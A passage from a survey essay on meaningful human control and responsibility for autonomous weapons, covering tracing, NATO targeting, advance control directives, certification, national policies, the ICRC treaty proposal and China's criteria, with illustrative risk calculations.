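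Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard have proposed a "moral gambit", which Chomanski (2023) examines in *A Moral Bind?*. People who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do things nobody predicted, and they volunteer in advance to accept responsibility for those things too. They do so as individuals, with as much information about the risks as their institutions can give them. Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal uses, so it cannot justify weapons meant to kill people.

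The gambit avoids imposing blame on someone who never agreed to accept it, as long as she could have refused. An officer whose career depends on agreeing may have little choice. Consent also doesn't give her more control over the weapon, so it cannot replace the first requirement of the tracing condition.

Chomanski doubts that armed forces would punish volunteers who had accepted responsibility in advance. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of law, two senior commanders recommended no punishment, and the defence secretary agreed. Chomanski also cites Amnesty International's finding that American military justice depends heavily on soldiers' own reports and on commanders who have little reason to pursue a case.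 People chose the target in Kabul, so the lack of punishment had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Chomanski allows that a volunteer may still feel her responsibility keenly and that outsiders may blame her, but the victims' families should not expect her acceptance to lead to a penalty.

### Whether responsibility gaps exist

Some philosophers think that the problem tracing is supposed to solve does not exist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine or an organisation did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed. They argue that this is incoherent:

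1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame somebody.
4. A responsibility gap would be a case in which blame is fitting but impossible, so there cannot be one.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also explain why people think they see responsibility gaps. Sometimes a terrible event is a pure accident and no one deserves blame. In other cases the blame is indirect, as with the drunk driver, and observers overlook the person who deserves it because she was far from the event. She could be a designer, an engineer, a software developer, a manufacturer or a regulator. Suppose again that the munition dives on a weather radar beside a school. If a tester skipped a trial, the tester is indirectly to blame for the deaths,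 but if everyone took proper care, the deaths are a tragic accident and no one is to blame.

This dispute is partly about how to define a responsibility gap. If a gap is any harm for which nobody had enough knowledge and control to be fairly held responsible, every blameless accident with such a weapon is a gap, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not deny that these accidents happen. Their argument works against the narrower definition, and it depends on the second step. Someone who rejects that step can say that the families have good reason to want a person to blame even though nobody deserves blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) concludes that the current concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

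Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would rather ask about "control gaps". A control gap exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. They measure the shortfall by the risk to others. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes people to an unacceptable risk, even on nights when he hits nobody. A sober driver dazzled by the sun may kill someone without having a control gap. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps. They can do this through meaningful human control, but also through safety engineering and rules about where a machine may operate.

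This correction is useful because a search for someone to blame can distract from making the weapon safer. But a weapon can meet one standard and fail the other. A very reliable munition that nobody understands might have no control gap and would still fail the tracing condition. If a commander launches a dangerous munition, knowing its faults and accepting the blame, the tracing condition is met despite a large control gap. People who care mostly about preventing deaths will prefer the test of risk. Those who think victims are owed a person who can explain what happened will want tracing as well.

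The person who answers for the outcome may not need to be at fault. Kozlovski distinguishes accountability (being a fit target for blame or sanctions) from answerability (being the person who can explain and justify what was done). Baum and colleagues propose a strict form of answerability in which people who deploy AI agents would owe an explanation even without fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. In the munition case, the commander would have to tell the families why she chose that weapon and that area, though she might deserve no punishment. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. If so, an investigator would have difficulty deciding which of many people should answer first.

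### What criminal courts require

A person who satisfies the tracing condition may still be innocent of any crime. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a pillar of Western criminal law is the principle that people are culpable only for what they control, which discourages punishing unlucky accidents. War crimes usually require more than control. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge by default. A defendant intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. To be guilty of the crime of attacking civilians, she must have intentionally directed the attack at them.

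The commander who sent a munition to search for a frigate among 40 merchant ships had about an 18% chance of hitting a merchant ship. Suppose she knew this, told her superiors she would answer for the result, and launched. If the munition sinks a merchant ship, the sinking can easily be traced to her, as the tracing condition requires. But she did not want to hit the ship, and an 18% chance is far from knowing that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, so prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would probably fail to prove intent. They might do better before a court that accepts recklessness, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Command responsibility would not easily cover this case either, because it concerns crimes by subordinates and a munition cannot commit a crime.

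Drink-driving law suggests another approach. Many countries punish people for driving drunk whether or not they hurt anyone, so prosecutors need not prove what the driver intended at the moment of a crash. A military code could make it an offence to launch an autonomous weapon without completing the required training and checks. This would punish the earlier choice, where tracing locates responsibility, and prosecutors could rely on training records instead of having to prove the commander's state of mind during the attack. The offence would not cover the commander in the frigate case, who understood her weapon and took the risk anyway. In her case, the remedy would have to come from military discipline, or from the state through something like Crootof's war torts.

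### Four properties of a drone that searches for vehicles

Because an engineer cannot build "moral understanding" into a drone, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards. The group, which included van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, combined engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers. They arrived at the properties through discussion, not experiment, and illustrated them with self-driving cars and hiring software. They regard each property as necessary and a matter of degree, but do not claim that the four together guarantee meaningful human control. The examples below apply the properties to a drone that searches a valley for lorry-mounted missile launchers.

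**An explicit moral operating domain.** Engineers specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify the situations in which a system ought to operate. The drone might be able to identify launchers in a market town, but its planners could confine it to the open valley, in daylight and away from occupied buildings. Software can keep the drone inside a mapped area, much as flight controls stop a pilot from exceeding an aircraft's limits. It is far less able to enforce a rule against hitting a lorry that is carrying wounded people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral boundaries stay blurred, and want people to judge the doubtful cases and be free to decide against using the system at all.

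The crew and the drone need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. A car is dangerous when its driver thinks the car is in control while its software treats the driver as in control. Similarly, a drone crew might believe that the drone holds its fire after losing contact, when it actually continues with its last order. The crew could also mistake the score in a label such as "launcher, 98%" for the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Designers could show how often such labels have been correct in similar traffic, and crews could rehearse losing contact with the drone.

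**Enough ability and authority to act.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on human-machine systems, which fits on one line:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task she cannot perform, or responsibility for a task she has no authority over. Suppose an operator may veto attacks by eight drones, each of which flags a vehicle every two minutes on average. A flag reaches her every 15 seconds on average, but she needs 40 seconds to study the image and check the map, so she can examine only three flags in eight. She has authority over every attack but not the ability to review them all, so blaming her for a strike she had no time to check would make her the scapegoat this property is supposed to rule out. With three drones, a flag would arrive every 40 seconds on average, which she could just manage if the flags came at even intervals.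 In practice they would come in bursts, so she would need fewer drones or a rule that an unchecked flag never leads to an attack.

**Links between the machine's actions and human decisions.** The forward link requires anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system to know at the time that they are responsible for it. The backward link lets investigators readily trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it. Suppose a staff officer lowers the drone's minimum confidence score for an attack from 95% to 85% because it has been missing launchers. The software should warn him that more civilian vehicles will now qualify as targets, and record his name and reasons. If the drone then destroys a milk lorry that scored 88%, investigators can see that the old minimum would have prevented the attack and who lowered it.

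Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this last property, which combines tracing with traceability, may require more than the original tracing condition, because they want people to log every relevant decision. The irrigation-pipe strike would fail on the forward link, since nobody had connected the known fault with a duty to act on it. The strike by the old munition would fail on the backward link. The log could become very large in a weapon programme, where hundreds of people choose training pictures, set thresholds and approve tests, and many sensors and programs interact. A complete record may therefore list 200 decisions without showing which of them mattered.

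### Attempts on military systems

Researchers have taken the tracing condition furthest in road traffic. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method for listing the people who might control an automated car, assessing how far each could exert meaningful control, and producing a score. The score helps designers compare two versions of a car. It would be harder to interpret for a weapon, where a high score for the operator might hide the fact that the commander did not understand what she was ordering.

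Military work has stayed more theoretical. In 2021, Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework that combines technical, organisational and governmental oversight of autonomous weapons. They were concerned that outsiders often can't verify whether a targeted killing was lawful or whether the intelligence behind it was genuine. Kozlovski lists a 2023 paper by Steen and colleagues as an application of the Delft approach to military drones. Calvert discusses a 2022 framework by Kwik that relates the weapon to its operator and surroundings, and criticises it for leaving out the other people who influence what the weapon does. This is a serious omission for tracing, because one of those people may be the person who understands the weapon.

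Calvert's paper synthesises existing research and reports no trial with a weapon. He finds that the defence debate still lacks the concrete detail needed to apply meaningful human control in practice. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as still mainly an academic idea. The 2026 paper by Baum and colleagues is also theoretical. No armed force is publicly known to have adopted the tracing condition or the four properties as a requirement for its weapons.

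An armed force could check much of the tracing condition before an attack by examining what the commander knows about the weapon and whether she accepts that she will answer for it. The proposals in Congress come close to this but fall short. The Senate's rule on records would provide only traceability, and the House version would name a responsible officer who might still not understand the weapon.

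## Human decisions made before launch, through command, oversight and certification

Several scholars and governments hold that human decisions matter most before launch. In their view, people can exercise enough control through planning, orders and tests, and critics who look for control only at the moment of firing overlook most of it.

### Control in the targeting process

In an ICRC blog post, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof supports this view with an example that involves no autonomous weapon. An F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Other people have already chosen the compound, checked that it is a lawful target, estimated the civilian harm and selected GPS-guided bombs. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch without seeing the target. Any meaningful human control over this attack comes mostly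 from people on the ground. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control".

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, traces that control through NATO's targeting process, drawing on doctrine, military courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Before the process begins, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, sets political aims and approves broad classes of target, such as air defences. The military commander and staff then work through six phases, which often overlap:

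1. They turn the political aims into specific tasks, with restrictions on civilian harm.
2. Analysts study the enemy's systems, sometimes for months, and propose targets. Staff check the intelligence and the law, and the commander approves a ranked list.
3. Specialists match each target with a weapon and estimate the damage to civilians.
4. The commander assigns targets to units and passes on any restrictions.
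5. The unit repeats these steps in more detail and carries out the attack.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed into the next round.

In the attack on the coastal radars, analysts would pick out the radars in the second phase, and nobody would launch a weapon until the fifth. Ekelhof concludes that a debate about weapons leaves out much of target selection. It also leaves out the software that determines what analysts see, which can influence the target list before anyone has chosen a weapon.

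Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, singles out one decision within this process, the last one that can still affect the violence. For a sniper, this is pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that staff can reprogramme in flight, it comes some time after launch, and for a machine sent to find and destroy tanks, it is the launch itself. Whoever makes this decision must be convinced that the effects will be lawful, and Roorda lists five things that person needs to know about:

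- the situation at the time;
- how the weapon will perform;
- how the situation might change before impact;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the law and the orders require.

A commander who is not convinced should postpone, restrict or cancel the attack. Like the American government, Roorda holds that the weapon need not make legal judgements, because a commander can secure a lawful result by choosing where to use it. He also notes that, paradoxically, a more sophisticated weapon may need tighter restrictions because its commander understands it less well.

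According to Roorda, NATO distinguishes targets that staff have fully investigated from those that merely belong to an approved class, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a target of the second kind appears, staff must gather more information and someone with authority must approve the attack. A munition that hunts for a type of vehicle attacks such targets without the extra information or the approval. Autonomy therefore removes a human decision from the existing process, and the commander has to compensate by setting limits in advance. Roorda suggests many such limits, but any assurance comes from them rather than from the fact that planning took place.

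The Dutch version of this approach locates meaningful human control in commanders' planning, which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call overly permissive. Almost any organised force plans its attacks, so requiring planning alone would exclude very little. The planning process can also break down under pressure. Ekelhof reports that NATO members have run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of starting a campaign, including in Libya in 2011. She leaves self-defence out of her analysis because no elaborate targeting process precedes it, so her account does not cover a ship's missile defences.

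### Command and the advance control directive

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) accepts that people cannot supervise some machines in real time and proposes commanding those machines in advance. A commander can be responsible for a force without controlling each part of it. Devitt quotes legal scholars who hold that a device remains under command if an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour.

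This is broader than command responsibility in criminal law, which concerns crimes by subordinates. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require commanders to prevent and report breaches by people under their control. A superior who had reason to know of a coming breach and did not take feasible steps to stop it can be held responsible. If a sergeant deliberately sends a munition into a village, the officer above him may be held responsible under this rule. The rule would not cover an error by the munition itself, as in the frigate case. Devitt therefore proposes a written "advance control directive" to provide evidence of the commander's own decision.

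The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. For a weapon, the commander would draft the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators, and would then sign it. More senior commanders would need to understand its main points and accept ultimate responsibility. Devitt suggests nine items, to be settled in detail by each state:

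- a description of the system, including its weaknesses;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs;
- the missions and limits authorised;
- the legal and policy rules that apply;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
- safety procedures;
- plans for recovering a damaged system;
- the records it must keep for later review.

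The drafting team would use simulation to show the machine's actions at a speed at which people can think about them. A ship's defences may have to respond to a missile raid in seconds, so the team would replay simulated raids slowly, discuss each decision and then set the conditions for firing. An uncrewed submarine may spend weeks crossing deep water at a few knots, which nobody can watch attentively, so the team would speed up the simulated voyage. During the real one, the log could report only changes that need attention.

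Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive ought to set out the justification. She does not argue that writing a directive makes an attack acceptable.

### Where the medical analogy fails

Devitt considers the objection that a patient who signs a care directive risks her own life, while a commander may be far from danger. She replies that commanders risk legal responsibility and moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from having done wrong. That is true, but it does not address consent, which is the more important difference. A care directive has authority because the patient is deciding about her own body. The people who live beside the radar have not consented, and the commander may endanger them only as far as the law of war allows.

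A patient's attitude to risk is a good reason to treat her differently from someone else with the same illness, but a commander's is a poor reason to expose one village to more danger than another. Devitt would include the commander's attitude to risk in the directive because IHL leaves proportionality to the individual commander's judgement, though she notes that courts also ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. A directive could safely record how much risk the commander accepts to her own equipment, but her tolerance for civilian deaths would need a justification that other commanders could accept.

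Care directives began in the 1970s mainly as a way to refuse treatment, whereas a control directive authorises force. If a care directive doesn't fit the situation, a relative or doctor can work out what the patient would have wanted, but nobody can interpret the instructions for a munition that has lost its radio link.

Devitt reports that medical researchers have found little connection between advance care directives and the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities. She answers that engineers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, which nobody can do with a dying patient. This answer is reasonable for a torpedo sent after one ship but weaker for a munition that searches a populated coast.

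The comparison is more useful as a guide to making a decision properly. In medicine, a directive carries more weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with experts, and it loses validity if someone misled her. By the same reasoning, a commander who never saw the bad test results has not really authorised what the weapon does. Investigators could check what she was shown and whether the strike stayed within the signed limits. Most of the standards considered so far would give them less to check. But a directive that permitted attacks on "any hostile radar in the province this month" would be very hard to breach.

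### Certifying the target and the weapon

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics, would ask less of the operator and more of the people who build and approve weapons. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that people often make bad decisions under time pressure. In 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on the radar aircraft supporting the fighters had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the pilots did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

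Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. A senior decision-maker, advised by lawyers, certifies that the target is legitimate under stated conditions. The manufacturer and the armed service buying the weapon certify that it can identify and engage such a target better than people would in similar circumstances. They would have to show through rigorous testing that it handles unexpected events, follows the rules of engagement and resists hacking. The certification standards would be international, though nobody has written them yet. Cummings would also end the American practice of indemnifying manufacturers against battlefield accidents, which would give them a financial reason to test honestly.

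Firlej and Taeihagh call this kind of assurance indirect control, because it relies on trusting a system's performance rather than a person's ability to override it. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already deserves such trust against fixed, well-mapped targets. It can fly over 1,000 miles and hit within metres of its target, and it matches the scene below to stored maps without machine learning.

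Her other case shows why the first level matters. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. The guided bomb worked as designed, so no test of the weapon would have prevented the deaths. The mistake came from faulty maps, and a review failed to catch it.

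Learning systems make the second level much harder to satisfy. Cummings gave the example of a vision system that misidentified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions, and she doubted that weapons relying on such software would meet it soon. Machine vision has improved greatly since 2019, so weapons built today need new tests before anyone draws the same conclusion about them. Her more lasting point is that engineers struggle to predict how learned software will behave in new conditions.

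Even under known conditions, it takes many trials to show that a weapon identifies targets more reliably than trained crews. Suppose crews misidentify one target in 100. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon does better, testers need about 300 independent trials without a mistake, because a weapon no better than the crews would have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If crews make one mistake in 1,000, the weapon needs about 3,000 perfect trials. Testers would need separate sets of trials for snow, darkness and decoys, and perhaps new ones after each major software update. If a weapon keeps learning in use, its certificate may no longer apply because the weapon has changed since it was tested.

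Certification can reduce mistakes, but it does not answer the moral objection to letting a machine decide who dies. Certification has nevertheless returned in American military writing. Deveraux (2026) finds a gap in Pentagon policy on how forces should use lethal autonomous weapons, and proposes a framework to fill it, with certification as one of its pillars.

### What Britain, NATO and Australia require

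Several official standards place human decisions throughout a system's life. Britain's standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is longer and more specific than the others. It bases policy on meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", which keeps meaningful human control as the aim but lets the means vary.

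| Text | Main requirement | Whom it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| British JSP 936 (2024) | Context-appropriate human involvement that achieves meaningful human control | Ministry staff and, through them, suppliers | Internal directive |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Member states | Political commitment |
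| Australian Defence AI Policy (2026) | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Australia's defence organisation | Internal policy |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Senior oversight, training, testing and safeguards | Endorsing states | Not legally binding |

JSP 936 distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. For every agreed context of use, they must state where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable. They must re-examine both if the context changes, so a team that had approved the radar munition for an empty coast would have to do this before moving it to a busy port. They must also constrain an AI system's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function, and give each use a risk rating that determines how senior the approving official must be. The riskiest uses can be sent to ministers for approval.

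The directive still leaves considerable discretion. Staff who cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the added risk, and the cover note calls the text an "aiming point or ideal end state". A parliamentary question in September 2022 asked how officers would know which weapons were acceptable. JSP 936 lists none, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. Where AI replaces an existing method, the ministry may also accept overall performance that is "at least equivalent", a lower standard than Cummings's.

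Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence now has a senior officer who oversees compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. As at the Pentagon, these overseers belong to the institution that wants the weapons, though outsiders do give advice. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that officials were considering updating the 2022 policy behind JSP 936, and that panel members wanted better ways for people to disagree with a machine. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no revised version appears to have been published by early December.

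NATO's wording, as quoted by The Cove, applies "human" to responsibility but not to judgement. Read literally, this means software could supply the judgement as long as a person was responsible for it. The allies probably did not intend this, but the text doesn't rule it out. The text also sets no penalty for a member that doesn't comply.

Australia's 2019 "system of control" comes closest to Ekelhof's distributed control. As Devitt describes it, control begins with law, policy and design and continues through testing, certification and training. The government then gives strategic guidance and approves the deployment, and commanders work under rules of engagement and targeting permissions. Reviewers may examine any stage afterwards, so the armed forces must keep an auditable record of decisions.

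The March 2026 policy does not turn these stages into a test that an individual commander can apply. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian officer who has 90 seconds to act on a target recommended by an ally's software. The officer's lawyer has 30 seconds to advise, and the officer does not know whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. The Cove proposes that units write their own procedures, such as requiring a second officer to approve riskier strikes.

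The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. The declaration calls on these states to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons, to train personnel, to test systems for well-defined uses, and to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It sets no minimum level of human control over attacks and creates no body to check compliance. A state that ignored it would risk little more than criticism from the other states.

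### When circumstances change after the decision

All these proposals face the objection that a sound decision can become a bad one before the weapon strikes. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later, the insurgents may have left and local people may have begun to return.

The danger to civilians grows with the time since the last check and with the number of sites a weapon might attack. Suppose a commander has confirmed that 20 sites are free of civilians, and that civilians return to each site after ten days on average, independently and with the same chance at any moment. The chance that civilians have returned to a given site *t* days after the last check is 1 − e^(−*t*/10).

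| Time since the last check | One particular site | At least one of 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| 6 hours | 2.5% | 39% |
| 1 day | 9.5% | 86% |
| 7 days | 50% | More than 99.9% |

After a day, the commander can still be fairly confident about any one site, but she is probably wrong about at least one of them. This supports Roorda's advice to shorten the time between decision and effect. The right time limit depends on the place, though, since six hours may be cautious in a desert but reckless in a town where families are returning home.

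Recall lets people act on what they learn after launch. It moves Roorda's point of no return closer to impact, but it requires a working radio link and someone who knows that the facts have changed. Cummings doubts that people will use recall well, because an operator watching the last seconds of a camera feed faces the same pressure that misled the F-15 pilots. A machine could also check the situation itself by comparing what it senses with the scenarios in its directive, as Devitt proposes. Planners could set it to stop if the two don't match, but a seeker that senses only radar signals would not detect that families had moved back.

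The remaining reply is renewed approval, under which the weapon's permission expires unless a commander extends it. If she checked all 20 sites again before each six-hourly renewal, the risk would return to zero each time and never exceed the table's six-hour figure. If she renewed it without new intelligence, the risk would keep rising. Frequent renewal also brings back much of the continuous supervision that advance decisions were supposed to replace. And if the munition had to stop when its permission ran out, an enemy could defeat it by jamming the link for six hours, which gives commanders a military reason to choose longer intervals.

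## Limits on the weapon and its effects

A rule can restrict the weapon so that less can go wrong between a commander's decision and the strike, instead of requiring frequent renewals to keep her decision up to date. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the most detailed proposal for such restrictions, and China has made a much narrower one. The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and hold that existing international humanitarian law (IHL) limits autonomous weapons well enough. All three positions concern what a weapon does more than what its commander was thinking.

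### The Red Cross scheme

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended a treaty banning two kinds of autonomous weapon. One ban would cover weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The other would cover those "designed or used to apply force against persons". Both bans apply to use as well as design, so a state could break them by using an otherwise lawful weapon in the wrong way. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons by:

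- **target type**, allowing attacks only on military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars;
- **duration and area**;
- **scale**, including the number of times a weapon may engage;
- **situation**, allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- **supervision**, so that people can, as far as feasible, watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

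In 2021 the ICRC offered the restrictions on targets and situations only as examples, but it made them requirements in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The paper sets no numerical limits on duration, area or number of engagements, so states would have to negotiate them or leave them to commanders.

The scheme depends on what counts as an "attack". IHL requires commanders to judge attacks, but a loitering munition may strike hours after launch, and some autonomous weapons can strike several times. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that began when somebody activated the weapon. At that moment the commander must ensure that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. She may sometimes judge military advantage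 across the wider operation. If several munitions are attacking the coastal radars to break up one air-defence system, she can consider that aim when judging each strike, provided the operation has defined limits.

In a transcript published by the United Nations, one delegation objected that IHL concerns anticipated effects and does not require perfect prediction. The ICRC partly accepts this, since it asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about effects. It does not specify how much risk of an unlawful strike a commander may accept.

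The ban on unpredictable weapons mainly targets software that keeps learning after launch and swarms whose combined behaviour nobody can reliably predict. In the ICRC's view, using them would amount to "blind firing". The wording could also cover neural networks that stay the same after launch, since nobody can fully explain them. Testers can measure how often such a network makes mistakes, so its effects are fairly predictable in familiar conditions. Whether the ban covers it depends on how strictly states read "explained". Of the limits on the weapon and its effects, this ban comes closest to a standard for people, since somebody has to understand the weapon.

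The ban on targeting people has a legal and an ethical basis. The legal argument is that a person's status can change within seconds, as when a soldier surrenders or collapses from a wound, and that the signs are ambiguous. States disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base remains protected from attack if he wants to sell them, but not while he is taking them to help the enemy. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

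Better sensors could weaken the legal argument but would not affect the ethical one. The ban only partly addresses the ethical argument, however, because a munition could still select a tank and kill its crew. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty wording that covers weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those whose target profile represents people. The ICRC wanted this added because the draft Geneva text had no such ban and no longer included an earlier provision restricting targets to military objectives by nature.

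That restriction matters because IHL also allows attacks on objects that become military through their location, purpose or use, such as a hill that dominates a road, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross or a hotel where troops are sleeping. If an army borrows a bus to carry soldiers, the bus is a lawful target during the journey and a civilian object afterwards. A munition searching for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may hit similar trucks carrying families fleeing the fighting. Under the scheme, a force could still attack the bridge or the hotel, but a person would have to choose that target and use another weapon.

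The restriction on targets would not protect the residents of an apartment block with a military radar on its roof, because the radar is a military objective by nature. The restriction on situations would protect them, because the munition could not operate there. Read literally, however, it would also stop an automatic missile defence from protecting a town. States would probably want an exception for defence, but the word "defending" already causes problems in the American directive.

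### How the limits reduce what a commander must foresee

Suppose a drone searches farmland for missile launchers. When it arrives, each square kilometre has two civilian vehicles on its roads, and one more sets out every hour. If the drone searches *A* square kilometres for *t* hours, the number of civilian vehicles it may meet is:

*n* = *A* × (2 + *t*)

Suppose also that the weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. If it examines each of n civilian vehicles once and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

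| Area | Time | Civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 30 minutes | 25 | 2.5% |
| 10 km² | 8 hours | 100 | 9.5% |
| 200 km² | 30 minutes | 500 | 39% |
| 200 km² | 8 hours | 2,000 | 86% |

Before the smallest search, the commander could have her staff look at most of the vehicles in reconnaissance images. Nobody could do that for 2,000 vehicles, many of which have not yet left home. Limiting the area matters more here than limiting the time. Cutting the area to a twentieth cuts the number of vehicles to a twentieth, but cutting the time to a sixteenth cuts the number only to a quarter, because many vehicles are already on the road when the search begins. Time would matter more on empty roads that civilians were about to start using.

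A limit of one engagement would cap the damage without making the first mistake less likely. In the largest search, a drone with plenty of missiles would make two mistaken strikes on average, while a drone limited to one engagement could make at most one. The restriction on targets lowers the error rate. If the drone were instead hunting utility trucks that soldiers had taken over, it might mistake one civilian vehicle in 20, and even the smallest search would carry a 72% chance of a mistake. The restriction on situations would reduce the risk most, because it would confine the drone to places where *n* is close to zero.

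Mistakes are less independent in practice than the formula assumes. If a common type of grain lorry looks like a launcher to the weapon, it could wrongly strike several of them in a single search, which is another reason to limit the number of engagements.

### China's five criteria

China listed the characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in April 2018, a few days before its delegation called for a ban, according to Lawfare. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the same five criteria define an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

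1. **Lethality.** It carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill. A drone that only jams radios is outside the definition.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task". If setting the search area and launching the weapon are part of the task, hardly any weapon qualifies.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once it has started, nobody can stop it, so a working off switch is enough to avoid the ban.
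4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A weapon that looks for something in particular, even badly, arguably does not do this.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggests banning weapons with all five characteristics, on the model of the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. None of these three familiar kinds of weapon meets the whole list, though the anti-personnel mine comes close:

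| Criterion | Anti-personnel mine | Radar munition with no radio link | Supervised missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Yes, once laid | Yes, once launched | No |
| Impossible to stop | Usually | Yes | No |
| Indiscriminate | Yes | No | No |
| Evolves | No | No | No |

The mine would escape the ban only because it does not learn. A weapon that killed regardless of target would already be illegal under IHL, so the ban would add little to existing law. China also describes its list as "not limited to" these five criteria, and if a weapon must meet every criterion, each addition would narrow the ban further. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article on a West Point website about the law of war, China kept this threshold through the 2025 talks, and this threshold excludes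 many of the autonomous capabilities China is developing.

China's conditions for "acceptable" weapons are much more demanding. Such weapons must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A radar munition that lost its radio link would not meet these conditions, but it would not be "unacceptable" either, because it is selective and does not learn. China does not explain what should happen to weapons that fall between the two categories. It leaves the regulation of acceptable weapons to each country, so the stricter conditions would have no international enforcement.

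### The argument that existing law is enough

At the November 2026 review conference, Russia again argued that existing IHL already governs autonomous weapons, according to JURIST. The United States set out the case for this view most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. Together with an argument that American diplomats have made in Geneva about enemies who face no restrictions, the case has five premises:

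1. IHL applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones.
2. It places duties on people, so weapons do not have to make legal judgements.
3. It requires attacks to be lawful and treats human control as only one means to that end.
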